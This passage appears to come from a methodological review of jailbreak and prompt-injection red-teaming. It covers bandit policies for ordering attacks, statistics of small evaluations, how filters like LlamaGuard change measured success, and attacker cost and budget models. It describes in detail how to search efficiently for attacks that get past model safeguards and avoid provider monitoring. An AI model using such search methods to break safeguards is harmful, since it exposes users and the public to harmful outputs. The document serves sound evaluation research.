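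Most of these complications disappear when each attempt either succeeds or fails, because an attack's average reward then determines its chance of at least one success in B independent attempts. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) shows a related result for graded rewards. For a common family of heavy-tailed distributions, the option with the highest expected maximum reward also has the highest average reward, provided that only rewards above a high enough threshold count toward the average.

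### Matching the objective to the claim

Each objective supports a different kind of robustness claim.

| Claim about the target | Objective | Suitable policy |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker new to this target reaches at most a given share of these goals | Many successes in total | Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence-bound rule |
| No single attack in the library works on more than a given share of goals | Best attack within a fixed budget | Successive rejects, then fresh attempts with the winner |
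| An attacker with B attempts will not achieve this one goal | One success | Highest updated chance of success first |
| No response will exceed a given severity | Worst single response | A mix of attacks, including those with rare extreme results |

For the first claim, the success rate should include failures during learning, because the attacker would have them too. For an attacker who already knows which attacks work, including those failures would make the estimate too low. If a policy reaches 20% of the first 50 goals and 60% of the last 50, its overall rate of 40% describes an attacker who starts without that knowledge, while the 60% rate is closer to what an experienced attacker would achieve.

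The second claim must be tested with fresh attempts because the attack that looks best in a search has often benefited from chance. Adaptive sampling also biases the averages computed from it.

### What 500 attempts can show

A test with 100 goals and a cap of five allows at most 500 attempts. Spread evenly over a library of 30 attacks, that is about 17 attempts per attack. For an attack with a true success rate of 20%, the standard error of the observed rate is then

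√(0.2 × 0.8 / 17) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points, so the tester could easily observe 10% or 30%. For a gap between 20% and 30% to be twice its standard error, the tester would need about 150 attempts with each attack, or more than 4,400 for the whole library. And if all 30 attacks had a true rate of 20%, the highest observed rate after 17 attempts each would typically be about 40%.

Stopping at the first success usually keeps the actual number of attempts below 500. In the scheduling experiment on GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling used about 2.5 attempts per goal, or roughly 250 in total. That is about eight attempts per attack on average, which would raise the standard error to about 14 points. A learning policy also spreads its attempts unevenly, so some attacks get hardly any.

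A test of this size can still rule out strong attacks. An attack that works 40% of the time has less than a 0.02% chance of failing 17 times in a row. But the exact ranking of the attacks that succeeded is unreliable, and the policy may not have found the best one by the end.

### Stale priors and changing targets

Because 17 attempts provide so little information about an attack, results from earlier tests are useful if they still apply. In the version of Thompson sampling above, the prior counts as much as seven attempts (κ + 2ε), so the new data outweigh it after eight attempts on the current target.

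Suppose an attack used to succeed 90% of the time but a new filter now blocks it completely, while a second attack with an earlier success rate of 30% still works. With κ = 5, the first attack must fail nine times before its expected rate drops below the second's starting value. With κ = 50, it must fail 98 times. In a test with 100 goals, the blocked attack could then use up one of the five attempts on nearly every goal. The resulting low success rate would look like robustness, but it would partly reflect the tester's outdated beliefs. With a weak prior, the tester instead uses more attempts to rediscover what earlier tests had correctly shown.

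The target may also change during the test. The proof for UCB1 requires each attack's expected reward to stay the same regardless of what happened before. A provider that updates a filter or tightens checks on an account breaks this condition. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* that success on a commercial system varied considerably with its exact settings and even the time of day. If the target changes during the test, an average over the whole test mixes results from different targets.

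Testers can reduce the problem by giving less weight to old results, for instance by multiplying the weight of every past result by 0.95 after each goal. The total weight of an attack's results then never exceeds 20. The policy adapts faster, but its estimates stay noisy even if the target never changes.

### The order in which goals arrive

An unusual set of early goals can mislead a learning policy. Shukla and colleagues showed this with a short fixed trial, a simple alternative to bandit learning. The tester runs all 70 attacks on roughly the first 129 of about 9,000 practice goals, picks the attack with the highest success rate, and uses only that attack afterwards. With one ordering of the practice goals, the chosen attack succeeded on 5.1% of the later test goals. Thompson sampling made about the same number of attempts but spread them over the whole practice list, and it succeeded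 on 67.2%.

The researchers looked for an ordering that would mislead the trial, and they report it for only one target model. The result shows how badly a short trial can go wrong, but not how often it does. This trial went wrong because the early goals were unrepresentative, which the tester could have prevented by shuffling the list. In a random sample of 129 goals, an attack that works 5% of the time would almost never beat one that works two thirds of the time.

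Shuffling also brings a test close to the conditions that most bandit guarantees assume. Auer and colleagues' proof for UCB1 allows the attacks' results to depend on one another, as they do when some goals are easy for every attack. A shuffled list doesn't quite meet the constant-rate condition, because each goal used changes the mix of goals that remain.

Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025) examined the difference between shuffled data and independent draws in *Online Learning in the Random Order Model*. They built a policy that keeps choosing one option until it sees a repeated loss value, then starts learning. If each value is drawn independently at random from T possibilities, a repeat comes after about √T steps, as in the birthday paradox. A shuffled list of T different values has no repeats, so the policy never learns. The policy is artificial, and they also give a general method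 for adapting ordinary policies to shuffled lists with almost no loss of performance. They conclude that shuffling usually gives the same rate of regret as independent draws.

If the tester cannot shuffle the goals, only a stronger kind of guarantee applies. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) make no statistical assumptions about how the rewards arise. Their policy EXP3 keeps a weight for each attack and chooses at random, mostly in proportion to the weights but with a small fixed chance for every attack. A success raises the attack's weight, and raises it more if the attack was unlikely to be chosen. Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* explains that such bounds hold for any assignment of rewards to options. They therefore cover an ordering of goals designed to mislead. Standard guarantees for Thompson sampling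 do not, because they assume fixed success rates, so Thompson sampling's 67.2% is an experimental result without a theoretical guarantee.

The stronger guarantee needs far more data. The regret bound for EXP3 is about 2.63 × √(n K ln K). With K = 30 attacks and n = 500 attempts, the bound is 594 successes, more than the number of attempts. It would take about 71,000 attempts to bring the guaranteed loss below 10 percentage points per attempt. In a test of ordinary size, shuffling the goals protects the result more than choosing a policy with a worst-case guarantee does.

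EXP3's guarantee compares the policy only with the best single attack for the whole list of goals. Suppose one attack works on every goal in the first half and none in the second, while another does the reverse. The best single attack then reaches 50%, and a policy that matches it has no regret, even though switching halfway would have reached 100%. The comparison also assumes that the attempts do not change the target. If a provider tightens its checks after a series of suspicious requests, a tester who had used a different attack throughout would have faced a different target, so low regret no longer shows how well that attack would have done.

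## Experiments that change only the search policy

Isolating the effect of a search policy requires holding the target model, goals, attack library and cap fixed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* comes closest to this design. Other experiments also change the attacks, the attacker's information or the computing power behind the search. They are weaker evidence about policy alone, but they cover more models and stronger attackers.

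### Four policies, one library

The scheduling study ran its 30 attacks against three target models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2, using the 100 JailbreakBench goals and at most five attempts per goal. To give the policies past results to use, the researchers first measured each attack's success rate on 50 different goals.

The simplest policy sorts the attacks by past success rate and uses that order for every goal. Another asks a language model, GPT-4o, to rank the attacks afresh for each goal, based on the past success rates and on short descriptions of the attacks and the target. Thompson sampling starts from the past success rates and updates them after each goal. The fourth policy combines the language model's ranking with feedback. It gives each attack the score

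31 − rank + ln[ (1 + successes so far) / (1 + failures so far) ]

and runs the attacks from the highest score down. An attack that the language model ranks first but that has failed 100 times without a success loses about 4.6 points, which puts it roughly level with an untried attack in fifth or sixth place. Feedback can therefore reorder the leading attacks, but it can hardly bring one up from the bottom of the list.

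The researchers also ran all four policies without the past success rates. The historical order then becomes random, and the other policies have to rely on descriptions or feedback. The table gives the share of goals reached within five attempts, with no added filter.

| Policy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical order | 99% | 90% | 77% |
| Language-model ranking | 99% | 90% | 79% |
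| Thompson sampling | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| Combined policy | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| Random order | 83% | 74% | 19% |
| Language-model ranking, no history | 96% | 82% | 55% |
| Thompson sampling, no history | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| Combined policy, no history | 97% | 82% | 61% |

With a history, the four policies were within three points of one another on every target. The tester's prior knowledge mattered much more than the choice of policy. On GPT-5.2, the sorting policy's score fell 58 points without the history. Thompson sampling's fell 14, because it could relearn much of the missing information during the test.

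DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the easiest target in all eight rows and GPT-5.2 the hardest, but the gaps between models are much less stable. Gemma-4-26B is 13 points easier to break than GPT-5.2 in historical order and 55 points easier in random order. Comparing scores from different rows can reverse the ranking, because Gemma-4-26B in random order (74%) looks more robust than GPT-5.2 in historical order (77%).

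The 58-point gap on GPT-5.2 is less certain than it looks, because it depends on which random order the researchers drew. They do not state how many orders they used, but all the scores without a history are whole percentages, which suggests a single run over 100 goals. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the random order succeeded on 15% of the goals in one attempt and 72% within three. If each goal had its own random order, every attempt would have the same average chance of success, and 15% at the first attempt would imply at most about 40% within three. The higher figure suggests that most or all of the goals shared one order, with a weak attack first and a strong one second or third.

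A different shared order could have given GPT-5.2 a score well above or below 19%. History fairly clearly helps, since it raised the score on all three targets, but the size of its effect on GPT-5.2 is uncertain.

### How much a filter appears to help

The researchers then put three published defences around GPT-5.2, one at a time. Backtranslation infers from the model's response what request could have produced it, which can expose a disguised intent. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of each prompt and combines the results. LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The tester's history still came from tests without any of these defences.

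| Defence on GPT-5.2 | Historical order, 1 attempt | Combined policy, 1 attempt | Historical order, 5 attempts | Combined policy, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 44% | 77% | 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 12% | 39% | 62% | 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 27% | 27.6% | 51% | 55% |
| LlamaGuard | 3% | 14% | 19% | 34.6% |

When the tester tries attacks in historical order, LlamaGuard lowers success within five attempts from 77% to 19%, an apparent benefit of 58 points. When the tester uses the combined policy, it lowers success from 79.8% to 34.6%, or about 45 points. The model and the filter are the same in both cases, so the 13-point difference comes from the tester keeping to an outdated order.

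With LlamaGuard in place, the attack with the best historical record dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the most successful. A tester who follows the historical order with a cap of five attempts never tries that attack. The success rate was 19% after three attempts, and the fourth and fifth attacks on the historical list did not raise it.

GPT-5.2 without any filter also scored 19% when the tester tried attacks in random order. Taking away the tester's knowledge therefore lowered the score as much as adding LlamaGuard did, and a reader who saw only the 19% could not tell which change had caused it.

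These figures come from 100 goals, so they carry some sampling error. If the four scores behind the 58-point and 45-point benefits were independent, the 13-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 8 points. The real error is probably smaller because the policies all faced the same goals. The gap between 19% and 34.6% is stronger evidence of a real difference, at about 2.5 standard errors even assuming independence. The highest achievable rate could be above 34.6%, since most of the library was not tried.

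At five attempts, all four policies rank the defences the same way, with LlamaGuard strongest, then SmoothLLM, then Backtranslation. At one attempt, the ranking depends on the policy. Backtranslation looks better than SmoothLLM in historical order (12% attack success versus 27%) but worse under the combined policy (39% versus 27.6%). This is because Backtranslation mostly stops the first attack in the historical order but not the next two, which raise the success rate to 50% by the third attempt.

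The order of the goals mattered mainly for Thompson sampling. Over five orders in each of six settings (the three unfiltered targets and the three defended versions of GPT-5.2), its highest and lowest five-attempt success rates were 2 to 8 points apart, compared with 0 to 2 points for the combined policy. The combined policy is probably more stable because the language model's ranking does not depend on earlier goals. Under LlamaGuard, Thompson sampling beat the historical order by 6 points on average, but its results spanned 7 points, so a single run would not reliably measure its advantage.

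### Random and expert search with the same techniques

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (July 2026) made a larger comparison for the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million valid attacks. A random search drew 1,000 of these. One experienced red-teamer then specified another 500 by hand, choosing techniques that tend to work in practice but not tailoring them to any model. Both pools covered the same 23 core strategies about evenly.

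The study counts *universal jailbreaks*, which are combinations that succeed on at least 75% of the goals in one domain. It covers five domains, with 72 goals each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. If many attacks each succeed on only a few goals, a model could therefore have a high ASR@B but no universal jailbreak.

Running 1,500 combinations on all 360 goals and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so Timm and colleagues used a three-stage filter:

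1. Try each combination on 8 goals per domain, and keep it for that model and domain if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new goals from the domain, and keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Run the remaining combinations on all 72 goals, and count those that succeed on at least 75%.

The first stage takes 240,000 attempts and should lose few good candidates. By the binomial formula, a combination that works on exactly 75% of goals has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8.

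| Target model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert pool was half the size of the random pool. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one domain, about 12 times the 6.3% share for random combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert share was 46%, about 26 times the random share of 1.8%. The gap between the models was also smaller under expert search. Grok 4.5 had 1.7 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 3.5 times as many under random search.

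The order of the models stayed the same, however, and the two searches largely agreed on where Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were weak. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the searches' average success rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed, rather than finding new ones.

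This is evidence that changing the search policy can leave a ranking intact, but its scope is narrow. With ten pairings, a correlation of 0.93 is compatible with a true value from about 0.7 to 0.98. All ten pairings come from the two models with weaker safeguards, and both pools drew on the same techniques. The study excluded adaptive attacks, which might find different weak points.

Judge errors also affect the counts. The automated judges missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes when checked against human labels. If those rates held throughout, a combination that truly worked on 90% of the goals would score about 69%, below the 75% bar, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher. The miss rate was similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for Grok 4.3, the version of Grok in the validation sample, so it should not distort the comparison between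 the two models much.

### Putting a price on the search

Timm and colleagues also express robustness as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because a real attacker may need only one, they also modeled the cost of stopping at the first.

This attacker takes combinations from the random pool one at a time. Each goes through a cheap screen of 8 attempts, and the attacker drops it if fewer than half succeed. Survivors continue to 103 attempts, and the attacker stops at the first combination that passes this longer test. The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is enough to give an attack with a true success rate of 85% an 80% chance of passing, while an attack at 75% passes only 5% of the time. The expected cost is

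c × [ 8 + s × (103 − 8) ] × (V / W) × R

Here c is the average price of an attempt and s is the average chance that a combination passes the screen, so the first two factors give the average cost of testing one combination. V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so V/W is the average number of combinations the attacker tries before finding one that passes. R corrects for near-duplicates. If ten working combinations are all versions of one idea, the attacker is in effect looking for one target rather than ten, and R rises above 1.

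Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a fifth of the combinations pass the screen, W is 20 in a pool of 1,000, and R is 1.5. Each combination then takes 27 attempts on average, the attacker goes through 50 combinations, and the expected cost is about $101.

For Grok 4.5, the estimates ranged from $102 for chemical threats to $206 for cyber threats. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they ranged from $307 to $581. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model. An attacker who skips the screen and gives every combination the full 103 attempts would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much, so even within this cost model, the price of breaking a target depends heavily on the attacker's search policy. The ranking of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the screen, the 75% threshold and the other settings.

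When a search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues set W to 3, following a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If a fraction 3/N of all combinations worked, a random sample of N would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. Finding none among 1,000 suggests, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.3% of such combinations work and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that does. The published lower bound on the cost is $14,200.

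The bound applies to an attacker's average cost, so Timm and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, and a space of 100 million combinations would contain 300,000 working attacks. The published bound is also the same for every model and domain where no working attack was found, even though the price of an attempt varies between models, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

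### Attackers who adapt to the defence

FAR.AI's attacks were static, and the scheduling study reordered a fixed library. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested attacks tailored to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the adaptive method they thought most likely to work and gave it ample computing power. They reached success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

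Even these automated attacks succeeded only 69% of the time on a selected subset of cases, while the participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively succeeded on all of them.

The results are strong evidence that a near-zero score against static attacks does not establish robustness. They do not isolate the effect of search policy, because the new tests also changed the attacks, the computing power and sometimes the attacker's knowledge of the defence. They also do not provide a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's evaluation method and warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable.

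Later tests on small open models showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the highest attack success rate against each defence and averaged these rates across defences. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against three defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken at rates above 70%. The gaps are rough estimates because the adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases per target model, all selected for vulnerability.

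In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output check in ordinary application code allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easier to write for secrets the developer knows in advance than for harmful advice, which is harder to define in code.

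*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of fixed rules about which actions an AI agent may take. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time in the static test and 2.6% in the adaptive one. The adaptive attack was a single handmade template aimed at a weak model, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work against the kind of search that Nasr and colleagues ran.

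An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a static test allows and can read the target's replies. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured the effects of these two advantages separately. Against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single fixed prompt per goal succeeded on 33 of 100 goals. An attacker who had up to ten attempts and learned only that each one had failed reached 70, and one who could also read the replies reached 72. With a defence that hardened the input and checked the output, the three figures were 11, 41 and 48.

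Most of the increase on this model therefore came from more attempts, and the benefit of reading the replies was not statistically significant in either case. But a test with 100 goals could easily miss a real benefit of a few points. The attacker model also had only 7 billion parameters, and a more capable one might make better use of the replies.

### When the ranking changes

Changing the search policy usually changes the scores, but whether it also changes the ranking depends on how evenly it affects the targets. In the formula v × D from search theory, the policy affects only D, the fraction of reachable goals that the test finds. If a weaker policy lowers D by the same factor for every target, the ranking stays the same. The ranking of two targets reverses only if D falls by a larger factor for the weaker target than for the stronger one, and the ratio of those factors exceeds the ratio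 of the targets' original scores.

The reversal between Backtranslation and SmoothLLM at one attempt fits this condition. The historical order achieved only 31% of the combined policy's score against Backtranslation, compared with 98% against SmoothLLM. The two defenses' scores under the combined policy differed by a factor of 1.4, so the unequal loss was large enough to reverse their ranking.

Large differences between models have been harder to reverse. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt injection method with four different attacker models against seven targets, with the same cap of 150 queries. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust target for every attacker, although success rates varied widely between attackers, from 18% to 69% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. The order of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash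 did depend on the attacker. The two weaker attackers did better against 3.8 Flash and the two stronger ones against 3.7 Flash, but the two targets' scores were never more than five points apart, and differences this small could be chance in a set of 100 scenarios.

The three weaker attackers all scored 0% against Gemini 4 Argon, and the strongest scored 13%. A weak policy can therefore score 0% against several robust models even if a stronger policy would get a different score against each. This may apply to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in FAR.AI's test.

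Other tests have found weaknesses in Claude Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 goals. An adaptive search succeeded on 5.0% of the goals against Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. These results are compatible with FAR.AI's count of zero, since FAR.AI used different goals and counted only attacks that worked on most of a domain.

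Franco also tried a single persuasive rewording without feedback, which succeeded on 0.4%, 3.0% and 7.6% of the goals respectively. The ranking is the same under both methods, but Fable 5.1 looks about as robust as Opus 4.8 under adaptive search and much less robust under persuasion. Part of this difference could come from the newer attacker model Franco used for Fable 5.1.

Even a large gap in robustness between two models can reverse when the attacks differ. One of the judges that Nguyen and colleagues used graded how specific and convincing each response was. By its verdicts, persuasive rewording succeeded on every goal against Vicuna-7B and on 36% against Qwen3-8B, while a fixed fictional scenario succeeded on 32% against Vicuna-7B and 50% against Qwen3-8B. Vicuna-7B is clearly weaker under persuasion. Qwen3-8B is probably weaker under the fictional scenario, although with 50 goals that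 difference is just under two standard errors.

Defences that perform similarly in a static test can also differ widely under adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bayoumi and colleagues compared a reminder of the model's safety obligations with a defence that marks the user's text as data rather than instructions. With one fixed prompt for each of 300 goals, attacks succeeded on 8.0% of goals against the reminder and 7.0% against the marking defence. With ten adaptive attempts, the rates rose to 16.3% and 31.3%. They did not repeat the hidden-reply experiment on this model, so it is unclear whether the extra attempts or the feedback caused the gap.

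Using one policy for every model can still produce an unfair ranking, because one developer may have blocked the attacks that the policy tries first while another has not. Testers could check for this by running a second policy that starts with different attacks. If the ranking reverses, the original result depended on the policy. Agreement between the two rankings would be reassuring mainly to the extent that the policies tried different attacks.

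## Units for the attacker's budget

The budgets discussed so far mostly count calls to the target model. Two attacks that each make ten calls can still use very different amounts of resources, because one may send fixed prompts while the other has a second model draft and revise each prompt first. Testers have also measured budgets in calls to an attacking model, tokens, arithmetic operations, dollars and hours of expert work. The most important unit for a given attacker is the one that measures the resource they run out of first.

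| Unit | What it leaves out | Attacker it limits most |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the target model | Work done before each call | Someone whose account the provider can restrict |
| Calls to an attacking model | The quality of that model, and exposure to the target's provider | Someone who depends on a paid or rate-limited model to write prompts |
| Tokens | Which model processes them | Someone with a token quota, or whose attack needs long conversations |
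| Floating-point operations | Detection, prices and earlier preparation | Someone running an open model on their own hardware |
| Dollars | Skill, and the risk of losing access | Someone who runs a large automated search through paid services |
| Expert hours | Machine costs, and differences in skill | A small team that designs attacks by hand |

### Target calls as a common budget

He and colleagues ran 11 published attacks with a shared cap of 100 target calls per goal. Three are sets of hand-written templates, one is Best-of-N sampling with random character changes, and seven use a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write prompts. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, GPT-4o, and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Refusals, blocked responses, and practice runs counted as calls, and ten responses returned in one batch counted as ten.

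*Beyond Attack Success Rate* measures the budget in target calls partly because every attack has to make them, whereas many attacks use no second model. A tester can also count calls exactly, even if the developer keeps the model's internals secret. The paper adds that each call gives the provider's monitoring another chance to notice the attack. If monitoring had an independent 3% chance of catching each hostile call, an attacker would get through 10 calls unnoticed 74% of the time but through 100 calls only 5% of the time. ASR@100 would then describe few attackers who have a single account.

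The cap on calls changed which attack looked stronger. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an attack in which the attacking model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of the 200 HarmBench goals within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. At 100 calls, Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5%. If the scores were independent, the first gap would be about 3.5 standard errors and the second just under two, so TAP's early lead is better established than its later deficit. The same reversal appears in the averages over all five targets on the JailbreakBench goals.

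| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |

PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each failure, ranked last of eight attacks with a budget of one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Rainbow Teaming, which builds a varied collection of prompts and reuses the strategies it learns, rose from sixth to third.

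He and colleagues redrew the goals 2,000 times for two of the targets to check how much the curves depended on the particular goals, and the curves kept their broad shapes. This check did not test for differences between runs or between attacking models. On the same HarmBench goals, Rainbow Teaming scored 0% against gpt-oss-120b with one attacking model and 22% with another.

### Models that change places at the same budget

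Two attacks with the same budget can rank models differently. Best-of-N and PAIR each had 100 calls per goal, with the same HarmBench goals and the same judge. Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of goals against GPT-4o and 71.0% against gpt-oss-120b, while PAIR succeeded on 78.5% against GPT-4o and 30.5% against gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o therefore looks more robust than gpt-oss-120b under Best-of-N's random resampling but much less robust under PAIR's iterative rewriting.

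Both gaps are more than three standard errors, far larger than chance would explain. The reversal recurred when He and colleagues changed the goal set, the attacking model or both. With the JailbreakBench goals, for example, PAIR scored higher than Best-of-N against GPT-4o (69% to 57%) but lower against gpt-oss-120b (36% to 74%).

Nine of the 11 attacks scored higher against GPT-4o than against the other model, and another differed by only half a point between the two. Best-of-N scored lower against GPT-4o, so a tester who ran it alone would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from those nine attacks.

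One possible reason is that the gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform wording. He and colleagues suggest this to explain why another attack that learns from the target's replies did badly on these models, though they did not test the explanation directly. PAIR also relies on the target's replies, whereas Best-of-N ignores them.

### Calls to an attacking model

Some attacks need few target calls because they do most of their computation before querying the target. ReNeLLM, which had the highest average success rate in the study, can redraft a prompt up to ten times before sending it. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 60% of the JailbreakBench goals with a cap of one target call, but averaged 17.5 calls to the attacking model per goal. PAIR needed a cap of 13 target calls to reach the same success rate and used 7.1 attacker calls.

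To reach a 90% success rate, ReNeLLM needed a cap of four target calls and averaged 30 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 target calls and averaged 20 attacker calls. ReNeLLM is the better choice for an attacker who might lose an account after a few suspicious requests. An attacker with secure access to the target but little capacity to run a second model might prefer Rainbow Teaming.

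The target's provider cannot see attacker calls if they go to a model on the attacker's own machine. If that model is small, such as Qwen2.5-7B, the calls also take little compute, so they would rarely limit the attack. Attacker calls matter more if the attack needs a leading commercial model to write its prompts, since that model's provider may impose its own limits.

Counting these calls ignores differences between attacking models. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with a Mistral model of similar size, the AutoDAN attack's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. The success rates of six of the seven attacks that use a second model changed by about five points or less, so the effect depends on the attack.

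### Tokens

Counting tokens, unlike counting calls, distinguishes a long conversation from a single short prompt. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the input and output tokens of the attacking model, the target and the judge for each goal. The total includes the hidden reasoning tokens of models that reason before answering, which the tester cannot read but which appear in the provider's usage statistics.

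*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots each attack's success rate against the average number of tokens it used. PAIR and one other attack had high success rates, but three others, including ReNeLLM, had competitive rates with far fewer tokens. Each attack ran with the settings from its original paper, so the plot has only one point per attack and doesn't show whether the two high-token attacks would still have done well with fewer tokens.

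A total token count also weights tokens from a small open model and a leading commercial model equally, although the commercial model's tokens may cost many times as much. Testers can avoid this by reporting each model's tokens separately.

### Floating-point operations

Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, are the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs when it runs a model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure a model's *work factor*, a term from computer security for the amount of computation needed to break a system. The paper estimates that a model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × L operations to process a text of L tokens. Calculating a gradient, which some attacks need, adds about twice that many.

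They compared three attacks. A template attack picks one of eight templates at random at each step, so a step uses one response from the target and one verdict from the judge. Each PAIR step also uses one response from an attacking model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the suffix search that also appeared in the Llama 2 comparison, evaluates 128 candidate strings and calculates a gradient at every step, so its steps require far more computation.

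Each attack had up to ten steps per goal and stopped at the first success. For every cap from one step to ten, the *risk-compute curve* plots the share of goals reached against the average computation spent per goal up to that cap. *Compute to 50% risk* is the computation at the first cap where the attack reaches at least half the goals, or infinity if it never does. The study covered ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters and ran each combination with ten random seeds. The table gives some of its HarmBench results, with computation in trillions of operations.

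| Target model | Attack | Success at ten steps | Compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before instruction training | Templates | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before instruction training | Gradient search | 100% | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gradient search | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gradient search | 73% | 399.7 |

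On the Tulu model, both attacks succeed on every goal within ten steps, but the gradient search needs more than six times as much computation to succeed on half of them. On the two Qwen models, the larger model appears somewhat more robust to gradient search when measured by success at ten steps, but the computation needed to reach 50% risk is 20 times as high as for the smaller model.

Much of that rise comes from model size. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the larger Qwen model is 15 times the size of the smaller one, and the compute needed to process a text is proportional to model size. The same number of steps could therefore take up to 15 times as much compute on the larger model, which leaves a factor of at least 1.3 to be explained by additional steps. An attacker who has to run the target does need the extra compute, but the increase is much weaker evidence that training made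 the larger model better at refusing.

The judge adds the same amount of compute for every target, which narrows the measured gap between small and large models when the attack itself uses little compute. The absolute figures also need some caution. The study's judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, so by the study's own formula one verdict should take about 32 trillion operations. Yet the template attack reportedly reached 50% risk on the smallest model with 8.2 trillion operations in total, including the judge.

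Measuring the budget in computation is most informative when the attacks or the sizes of the targets differ. When one attack runs on two models of the same size, computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so an ordinary plot of ASR@B shows nearly the same thing. For example, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that PAIR did better against a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B than against the ordinary version at low computation, but worse at high computation. The success rates at ten steps, 75% against the safety-trained version and 98% against the ordinary one, don't show PAIR's early advantage against the safety-trained version. Because the two versions are the same size, success rates at one, two and four steps would probably have shown it too.

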